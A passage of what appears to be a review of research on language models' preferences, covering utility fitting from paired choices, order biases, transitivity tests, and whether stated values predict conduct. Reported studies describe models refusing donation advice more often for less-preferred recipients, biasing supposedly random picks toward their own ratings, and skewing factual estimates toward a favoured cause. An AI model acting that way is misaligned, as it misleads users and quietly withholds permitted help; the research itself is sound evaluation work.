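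The average change in the probability of "yes" was between 6 and 22 percentage points in every tuned model except the smallest Qwen3, where it was 71 points. As with form bias, a given pull changes the probability most when that probability is near 50%. In about two thirds of the pairs, the models gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99%.

*AMEL* (2026) describes a test that placed 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no", before a new item. Adding more verdicts did not strengthen their effect on the new answer. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores jumped when the same survey items were put in a different order. How far an item had moved made little difference, which suggests that the models were reacting to the changed prompt as a whole.

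Armstrong's inserted answers probably exaggerate how much this effect makes instances disagree in practice, because they include answers that a model would almost never give. If 99% of instances say that chess is a game, nearly all of them have the same "yes" in context when they answer the next question. The effect matters most when instances are closely divided on the first question. If they split evenly, a 17-point effect, the average for Llama 3.1 8B, would leave the two halves 17 points apart on the second question.

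## Ranking outcomes through paired choices

A model's answer to a single question changes with wording, answer format and earlier conversation. Another way to look for the model's values is to collect thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking explains them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single ranking of outcomes explains the choices of large models well. Two 2026 studies applied stricter tests and found reversals and cycles that a single ranking should not produce.

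### From choices to scores

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak", and others concern the world, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt showed two outcomes, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, asked again, and pooled the answers from both orders. If a model picked the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, its estimated probability of preferring the kayak was 70%.

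Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about. It began with a random set, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar current scores and had appeared in few comparisons.

A *utility model* gives each outcome a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Whenever the language model compares two outcomes, the Thurstonian model assumes that each one's utility is a fresh draw from its own bell curve, and that the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

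P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The function Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. If x scores one point more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the same one-point gap gives 69%.

Models of this family, called *random utility models*, treat every choice as a comparison between fixed scores plus noise, so a 70–30 split counts as a moderate preference rather than a contradiction.

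A statistical model with enough free parameters can fit almost any set of choices. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the fitting and checked whether the fitted scores predicted the language model's usual choice on those pairs. This test is meaningful because the fitted model has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, and there are many more possible pairs.

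### Coherence and scale

The study covered 18 open and five commercial models, none newer than 2024. Mazeika and colleagues found that several signs of coherence were stronger in models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects.

More capable models were more decisive, with pooled probabilities further from 50%. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Preferences without cycles are *transitive*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of trios, because two of the eight possible combinations of three choices are cycles. The fitted scores also predicted larger models' choices on held-out pairs more accurately.

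One test went beyond simple outcomes and used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, a lottery's utility equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. Larger models came closer to this rule, whether or not the prompt gave probabilities. Without stated probabilities, for instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual candidates winning.

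Another test asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option that scored highest in their paired choices more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance, since there were many paintings to choose from, but a substantial minority of answers differed from the top-ranked option.

A low rate of cycles is fairly easy to achieve with a list of outcomes this varied. A cycle is unlikely among an asteroid strike, a kayak and ten dollars, because the model values them so differently. Any cycles will mostly involve outcomes that the model values about equally, and few random trios from the list are that closely matched.

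Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed the same when the prompt changed. They translated the outcomes into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long software-engineering logs. The scores correlated highly across all the changes, but the changes in framing were mild. One replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?", which does not reverse the question or add a reason. Telling a model to answer as a named politician had a much larger effect. The scores it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

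### What averaging over order removes

Pooling both orders can hide a strong order effect. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A, the one listed first, in both orders. Pooling gives each outcome 50% of the choices, the same as for a model that answers at random.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o expresses indifference in a forced choice by picking whichever option is labelled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was lowered to $1,000. A random utility model can represent this behaviour because pooling the two orders gives each outcome 50% of the choices, which corresponds to equal scores. Pooling also made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices across many models.

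That improvement is weaker evidence of indifference than they suggest. The fitted scores belong to outcomes, so they cannot represent a preference for the first position. Removing that preference should improve the predictions whether it expresses indifference or is a bias. The car example also fits both explanations. Huang's experiments on yes/no questions showed that a constant pull towards one answer mainly changes close decisions, so a constant pull towards A would also affect the choice at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000.

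Testing sums in between would help distinguish the two. If GPT-4o values the car at exactly $3,000, a few hundred dollars more should make it choose the money in both orders. If order decides the answer at both $2,000 and $5,000, GPT-4o cannot be indifferent in the ordinary sense, because the car would have to be worth both amounts.

Pooling the two orders can also make a clear preference look weak. Suppose a model would choose x over y 84% of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to a scaled difference of 1 in the formula. If coming first adds 2 to this difference and coming second subtracts 2, the model chooses x almost every time when x comes first but only 16% of the time when x comes second. With equal numbers of each order, the pooled rate is about 58%.

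| Position of x | Scaled difference | Probability of choosing x (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 99.9% |
| Second | −1 | 16% |
| Pooled | – | 58% |

The pooled figure still ranks x above y, but it doesn't match the result from either prompt a user could send, and it understates the preference that remains once the effect of position is removed. Huang's method avoids this by measuring that effect separately instead of averaging over it.

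### From scores to exchange rates

The most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people, a measures how much that number matters, and b is the country's starting value. The formula then gives the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

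This figure depends heavily on how much the number of people saved affects the model's choices. If a is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate means that b differs by a ln 10, which is also the difference in utility between saving ten people and saving one person from the same country. So if a model is only slightly more likely to save ten people than one, a slight preference between countries is enough to produce a ten-to-one rate. The rate does not show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

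The wording of the question adds to the doubt, because a model asked which state of the world it would prefer may interpret this as asking which piece of news is more welcome, without assuming that choosing one outcome prevents the other. One reader of the paper reran the published code and found that GPT-4o-mini chose receiving $30 over saving someone from a terminal illness 68% of the time when saving the life was listed first. With the options swapped, it almost always chose to save the life. It chose to save the life in both orders when the prompt spelled out that the person would otherwise die and that saving them meant receiving no money. With similarly explicit wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

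This re-test was informal, and the paper's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the life when given the original $30 prompt. But its result is consistent with that of Khan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o stopped favouring any country once they added a neutral option. High correlations between scores from different wordings would not rule out such a change, because the scores can keep nearly the same order while the exchange rates calculated from them shift greatly.

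### Improving an outcome step by step

Mazeika and colleagues tested new pairs made from the same list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences carry over to new outcomes, in the sense that improving an outcome never makes a model less likely to choose it.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The original and its six variations form a seven-step ladder, on which one property, such as the severity of a recession, improves at each step. After human reviewers had checked the ladders, GPT-5.5 audited 146 of them. To survive, a ladder had to meet three conditions:

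- GPT-5.5 preferred the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons.
- It recovered the full order when it saw all seven steps shuffled.
- It did not find strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the chosen property.

One hundred of the 146 ladders met all three conditions. The last condition was lenient because it allowed inconclusive results. Only nine of the 146 passed that check outright and 115 were inconclusive, so at least 91 of the final 100 had an inconclusive result. Some steps may therefore have changed more than one thing.

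Ajayi and colleagues then paired each step with the same 30 comparison outcomes, making 210 pairs per ladder. They presented every pair ten times in each order at temperature zero, for about 420,000 calls per model. For each ladder and comparison outcome, the seven win rates form a curve. They count a curve as *strictly monotone* if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of each model's 3,000 curves that were strictly monotone.

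| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | no reasoning mode |

Disagreement about which step was better cannot explain most of the failures. When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of a ladder directly, it picked the better one at least 99% of the time. Yet in about half of its curves, a better step was chosen less often than the step below it when each was paired with the same comparison outcome.

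Coherence did not rise with size in this study. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the small Llama model was slightly more coherent than either version of GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make its values more coherent, but they did not test this. Their result does not overturn the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, which came from different tests and included much weaker models.

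Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 percentage points, but Opus 4.6 and Nemotron gained only 4 and 2 points, and GLM-4.5 lost almost 9. The evidence for the general claim that reasoning makes preferences more coherent therefore comes mostly from one family of models.

Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between subjects. Among models without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the final set has only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a badly written ladder could account for much of the difference.

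### How strict the ladder test is

A seven-step curve has six transitions, and a dip at any of them makes it fail. If dips occurred independently, a model that avoided them at 92% of transitions would pass on 61% of its curves (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). This is close to the average of 59.5% across all 16 model configurations. The next table shows the same conversion for six of them, along with the share of curves that have a statistically significant upward trend, which is one of the study's looser measures.

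| Model | Strictly monotone | Dips per step (calculated) | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 32% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 20% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 14% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 9% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning off | 71.9% | 5% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 4% | 58.0% |

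Apart from Nemotron, the models that did better on one measure did worse on the other. Flat curves probably explain this. If a comparison outcome beats all seven steps every time, the steps' win rate is zero throughout. The curve passes the strict test because it never falls, but it has no upward trend. This result is coherent, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to the improvements.

Opus 4.6 has the highest strict score, 80.1%, and the flattest average curves. At least 22% of its curves with reasoning on passed the strict test without a significant upward trend, so the score partly reflects how lopsided the comparisons were.

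A model can also fail the strict test because of dips too small to matter. Most models gave yes-or-no choices at temperature zero, so their repeated answers were probably nearly identical and many of their win rates would tie. Ajayi and colleagues instead scored the GLM-4.5 base model by its probabilities, which rarely tie, so a fall from 61.2% to 61.1% would count as a failure. This may be why the base model passed on so few curves even though most of them rose.

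Random variation has a similar effect. If a model chose the ladder outcome with a probability of exactly 95% at every step, its true win rate would never fall, but with 20 samples per step, only about 1.6% of its observed curves would be free of dips. The reasoning models passed far more often than this, so such variation cannot have been common in their curves, though it may still account for some of the failures. Ajayi and colleagues define a resampling measure that allows for this noise, but the headline scores do not use it.

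Two more of the looser measures show that the models did respond to the ladders. The first finds the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls, which explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. The second fits a formula to 80% of the pairs and uses it to predict the choices in the rest. The score is how often the formula gives a higher probability of choosing the ladder outcome to a case where the model chose it than to a case where it didn't. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the step labels were shuffled. The shuffled score is well above 50% because the comparison outcome still helps predict the choice.

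The ladder study therefore shows that models' choices usually move in the right direction but are often wrong between neighbouring steps. These errors limit the claim that models have coherent utilities. They are much weaker evidence for Ajayi and colleagues' description of models' preferences as "inherited distributional regularity", because such regularity could also produce smooth curves.

### Several orderings in one model

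A model could also make inconsistent choices by switching between rankings that are each consistent. For example, it might answer according to one of three orderings, each a third of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, take this idea from voting theory.

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B | A |
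| B > C > A | B | B | C |
| C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

When the choices are pooled, majorities favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, although none of the three orderings contains a cycle. A random utility model can't represent this well because any ranking of the three outcomes gets at least one majority wrong. Since the pattern is symmetrical, the model's best fit gives all three outcomes the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

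To look for such patterns, Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In the two subjective tasks, they chose the funnier of two jokes and decided which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, they chose the more populous of two American cities and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with the options labelled by randomly chosen letters.

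The test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In the example above, the model should choose A over C at least two thirds of the time but does so only one third of the time, a shortfall of 33 percentage points.

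Sampling error alone will produce some shortfalls. To find out how many, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the gap between the two items. They then used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial data sets and compared the shortfalls in these with those in the real data.

The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. This remained true when Chawla and colleagues examined one prompt wording and one order at a time, so neither changes in wording nor changes in order can be the whole cause. The size of the excess varied widely. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall exceeded the chance level by about 9 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to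 matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. Mazeika and colleagues' model escapes this conclusion, because it lets the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives these probabilities:

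| Choice | Scaled difference | Probability (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/√16 = 0.25 | 60% |
| B over C | 1/√1 = 1 | 84% |
| A over C | 2/√16 = 0.5 | 69% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, so a single ranking with unequal noise can fail the test. But that ranking cannot produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

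Unequal noise poorly explains the ladder results. When a model almost always picks the better of two steps in a direct comparison, the formula allows dips only where both steps' win rates are close to 0% or 100%.

### Counting the orderings

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture model with up to five orderings. Each ordering k has a weight π, which is the share of choices it governs, and gives every item i a score θ. The probability that ordering k chooses item i over item j is:

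p = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Huang's analysis, and α is the chance that the model picks at random, regardless of the scores. The overall prediction is the average of p over the orderings, weighted by π.

Because some orderings may have very little weight, Chawla and colleagues report an effective number:

k_eff = exp(−Σ π ln π)

Two orderings with equal weights give a value of exactly 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. An asterisk marks results for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

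| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

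The highest counts are the least reliable. The mixture model allows at most five orderings, so a result of 4.89 might have been higher without that limit. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five.

Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B used a single ordering on the Moral Machine dilemmas, protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The human answers, pooled from many people, split into three orderings. The largest had 59% of the weight and resembled Gemma 4's (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. Gemma 3 12B's two main orderings matched neither of these, and Chawla and colleagues could not find a clear principle behind them.

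Two models can also look alike only because averaging their orderings produces similar rankings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings on the Moral Machine dilemmas, even though some of their individual orderings disagreed.

The factual tasks show that a model can have several orderings without having rival values. Ranking cities by population involves no moral judgment, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B switched between orderings that disagreed about Denver. Two with a combined weight of 41% put it third among the 50 cities, and the ordering with the most weight put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. OLMo 3 7B needed about twice as many orderings for city populations as for the Moral Machine, so a high count alone does not indicate moral disagreement within a model. Confusion about particular items could produce several orderings in moral tasks too.

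The mixture model predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. But the single-ordering models used the same amount of noise for every item, so the result does not show that the mixture model would outperform the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

The mixture does not account for everything, since Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the Moral Machine but still failed the transitivity test on it. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise as another possible explanation, and they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. They also ran each comparison as a separate prompt, so they could not test whether one instance would keep to one ordering throughout a conversation. This matters for predicting how a fleet of instances would behave.

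### Accurate predictions from an imperfect ranking

A single ranking can predict most choices and still be wrong wherever the options are close. For example, 30 outcomes might fall into ten groups of three. A model could always prefer outcomes in a better group to those in a worse one, while its preferences within each group form a cycle.

Of the 435 pairs, 405 are between different groups. A ranking that puts the groups in the right order predicts all 405, so it is at least 93% accurate even if it gets every pair within a group wrong. Only ten of the 4,060 trios (about 0.25%) are cycles. The model looks highly coherent by both measures, yet it has no consistent preference within any of the ten groups.

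Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes probably resemble this example, because a list that runs from kayaks to asteroids contains many easy pairs. Their accuracy measure also considers only which side of 50% a choice falls on, so a ranking that predicts x counts as correct whether the model chooses x 55% or 99% of the time. The later studies focused on harder cases. Neighbouring steps of a ladder differ only slightly, and a strict pass requires every step to be in order. Strong stochastic transitivity depends on the exact probabilities as well as on which outcome wins.

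The usefulness of a fitted ranking therefore depends on which choices it is used to predict. It should correctly predict whether a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a kayak. But people tend to ask for advice when two options seem about equally good, and a ranking with high overall accuracy may still predict the model's choices between such options poorly.

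## Comparing stated values with conduct

A coherent ranking of outcomes shows that a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether the ranking predicts what the model does when it writes, gives advice or carries out a task.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome. Three were saving the lives of people of a given religion, people from a given country, and animals of a given species. The fourth was a government policy, such as a larger child tax credit or a nationwide ban on abortion.

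Zhou and Ackerman first fitted a ranking to each model's paired choices, using the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. They also almost always placed saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote these prompts in pairs that differed only in whether the promised outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority verdict counted.

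If the ranking worked as a motive, the entry written for the preferred outcome should have won more often. It won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman also split the results into 28 cells, one for each combination of model and task, and found no statistically significant advantage for the preferred outcome in any of them.

The 51.2% excludes ties, in which the judges did not agree on a better entry. Ties made up more than half of the comparisons (4,535 of 8,400). The result for the 28 cells is weaker evidence than it seems, because each cell had only about 138 decided comparisons. After the correction for testing 28 cells at once, a cell needed a win rate of roughly 64% to count as positive. Even if the true rate were 55% in every cell, there would be about an even chance that no cell counted as positive. The overall average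 is more informative, and it makes a true rate above 54% unlikely.

### Whether the test could detect better work

This null result would mean little if the tasks left no room for improvement or the judges could not recognise an improvement. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and the same kind of judging.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate of the first |
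|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls the model "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instruction produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 cells, and the three exceptions were all in translation. The promised reward in both prompts of that comparison was funding for care at a children's hospital, so the reward could not explain the difference. The instruction also lengthened incident reports by about 66 words on average, whereas a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two, which could be due to chance.

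The models also were not already doing their best work for every reward. Entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than entries written for the children's hospital without the effort instruction, which had plenty of room to improve. The win rate did not reliably rise when a model ranked the two outcomes further apart, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

### What the null result leaves open

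Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". Their experiment cannot support a conclusion that strong, because a hypothetical reward may not activate a preference that would affect behavior in other settings. The models had no evidence that the sponsor existed, and most of the prompts told them to focus only on the task.

The models wrote worse entries when success would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the promised outcomes completely. They may have been reacting as training leads them to react to harmful requests in general, and they did refuse some of these prompts. A preference may also have affected their conduct. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes without using the models' rankings, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

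The low-ranked outcomes were also often good ones, which gave models no reason to write bad essays. Saving one Norwegian, for example, is less valuable than saving 60 Kenyans but still good. Equal quality doesn't show a lack of preferences either, since a careful translator does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. Some of the policies give a stronger test, because models ranked a national abortion ban near the bottom and might well see it as harmful. But even among policies, larger gaps in the ranking had no significant effect on quality.

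The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't predict how well it performs tasks a user has requested. It provides much less evidence about tasks in which the model has to make a choice.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, studied choices and performance in the same models. They tested five leading models on 72 possible donation recipients, but name neither the models nor the recipients. Each model's preferences were much the same whether it compared the recipients in pairs or ranked a list of them directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

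The table shows how closely each kind of conduct followed the stated preferences. A positive correlation means that the model favoured the recipients it preferred.

| Conduct | Rank correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Agreeing to give donation advice at all | 0.57 to 0.83 |
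| Answering reading questions correctly to earn a donation | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The advice matched the preferences so well partly because the two questions were nearly the same. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world", which is probably also what someone choosing where to donate wants to know. The match shows that models are consistent across two closely related questions, but it is a weak test of whether a preference affects conduct.

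Refusals are a harder test, because a model's ranking of recipients doesn't directly imply whether it should help. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each pair of recipients, up to 100. All five models needed more attempts when they ranked the recipients lower. This could have a common cause, since training may have taught models both to rate any controversial recipients lower and to avoid giving advice about them.

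The link between preferences and behavior mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured accuracy. They gave the models yes/no questions about short passages, and the user promised to donate a cash prize to a named recipient if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. The strongest correlation was 0.64, but the practical effect was negligible, since that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred.

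On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, none of the models did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. These tests could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. Each model made 400 attempts per group at the hacking tasks, so at a success rate of 80%, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

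### Picking at random

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferences can affect its choices even when the user asks it to set them aside. They had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't agree with friends on a plan asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random.

GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation was still 0.53 when it could look up the current time as a source of randomness, because it often saw the time before deciding how to turn it into a choice. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both showed bias at a lower reasoning setting but not at the maximum.

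The picks may reflect what the model judged good for the user, since GPT-5.5's ratings of how much the user would benefit predicted them almost as well (0.80). Either way, something the model stated in one context predicted its choices in another.

Another of their experiments gives evidence on whether hypothetical rewards can influence models at all. A user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet: they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would benefit the good cause.

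These models reacted to a donation that was as hypothetical as Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor, so the sponsor's rewards probably didn't fail only because they were hypothetical. The bet set a good cause against a bad one, and changing an uncertain estimate is easier than writing a better essay. Either difference, or the choice of models, could explain why the bet had an effect.

Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of effort, in which models tried to send money with a tool that always failed. The models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Persistence may therefore depend on preferences even if writing quality doesn't, but the test had only 50 runs per recipient, so a larger study is needed.

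### Broad values and everyday dilemmas

The preferences in these experiments were about specific recipients, activities and outcomes. Models' statements about much broader values, such as tradition or benevolence, seem to predict less about their conduct.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured models' professed values with the 40-item questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values. To measure values in practice, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write an action for each value in each situation. From these they made 15,000 four-option questions, with each option representing a different value. A model's score for a value was the share of times it picked that value's action.

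The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices averaged only 0.32 for ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It was 0.41 for 47 people who took a shorter version. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action.

The size of that gap is very uncertain because each correlation is calculated from only ten values. A correlation of 0.32 from ten points has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.39 to 0.79. Testing ten models adds little information because their average choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The data therefore cannot show whether professed values predict choices fairly well or not at all, or whether models differ from people in this respect.

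The two measures also differ in that respondents to the questionnaire rate how much they resemble a described person, while respondents to the dilemmas choose what to do about somebody's job, savings or marriage. Individual people differed greatly in their choices, yet the averages for people and models had a correlation of 0.99. Perhaps the actions written for certain values were better advice. If so, a model could profess one value and recommend an action that represents another without contradicting itself.

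In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues asked four of the models which option best reflected a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. When they asked the models to act as a person who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value of achievement.

Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. It reaches 10% if they count only the questions a model first answered correctly, but this restriction exaggerates the drop. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so ordinary inconsistency can only lower it. Even a person who values achievement might put a sick child before a promotion. The drops are also small, and they concern how well a model plays a part, not whether it acts on values it states as its own.

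### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles models endorse with the choices they make in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several matching scenarios. Their simplest measure is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its choices in the scenarios follow it.

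The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a difference of that size, a model that always endorsed a principle would follow it in fewer than two thirds of the scenarios. The difference varied widely between questions, from none on one of Gemini's questions to a complete reversal on one of GPT-4.1's questions about risk.

Some differences between a model's stated values and its conduct are not contradictions. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching scenario has the model play Peter, who must choose between two women. The general question is about what people do, so the answer doesn't imply what Peter should do. In another pair, a model whose stated answers oppose gender stereotypes must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A blog review by lydianottingham,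 *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to both examples.

A question about sacrificing one life to save five is a better test. In one scenario, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person, so a model that endorsed the sacrifice should choose to swerve. In the other scenario, swerving would kill two people. Someone could accept the first trade and reject the second without being inconsistent.

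Gu and colleagues used a fresh conversation for every prompt because they saw that models often tried to stay consistent with principles stated earlier in the same conversation. A model's conduct may therefore match its stated principles more closely within one conversation than across separate ones.

### Matching the question to the conduct

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour weakly, while stated intentions to do a particular thing predict it substantially better. Much of the evidence on models fits this pattern. Stated values carried over best when the task left the model a choice and the tester had asked about nearly the same choice, as with donation advice, and worst when the model could act on a preference only by doing a requested task better or worse.

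However, a close match doesn't guarantee a good prediction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used models' answers about their preferences to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions about a model's own payoff were the most consistently wrong. The errors' effects on the other player and the environment varied by game and model.

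## Predicting many instances from a few tests

A fleet of model instances may be asked the same question millions of times, in wordings and conversations that no tester tried. How well a few tests predict its answers depends on how the tester spreads them across wordings and conversations, and on whether the tester wants to predict the fleet's average answer, one particular instance's answer, or the worst answer any instance will give.

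### One phrasing or a hundred

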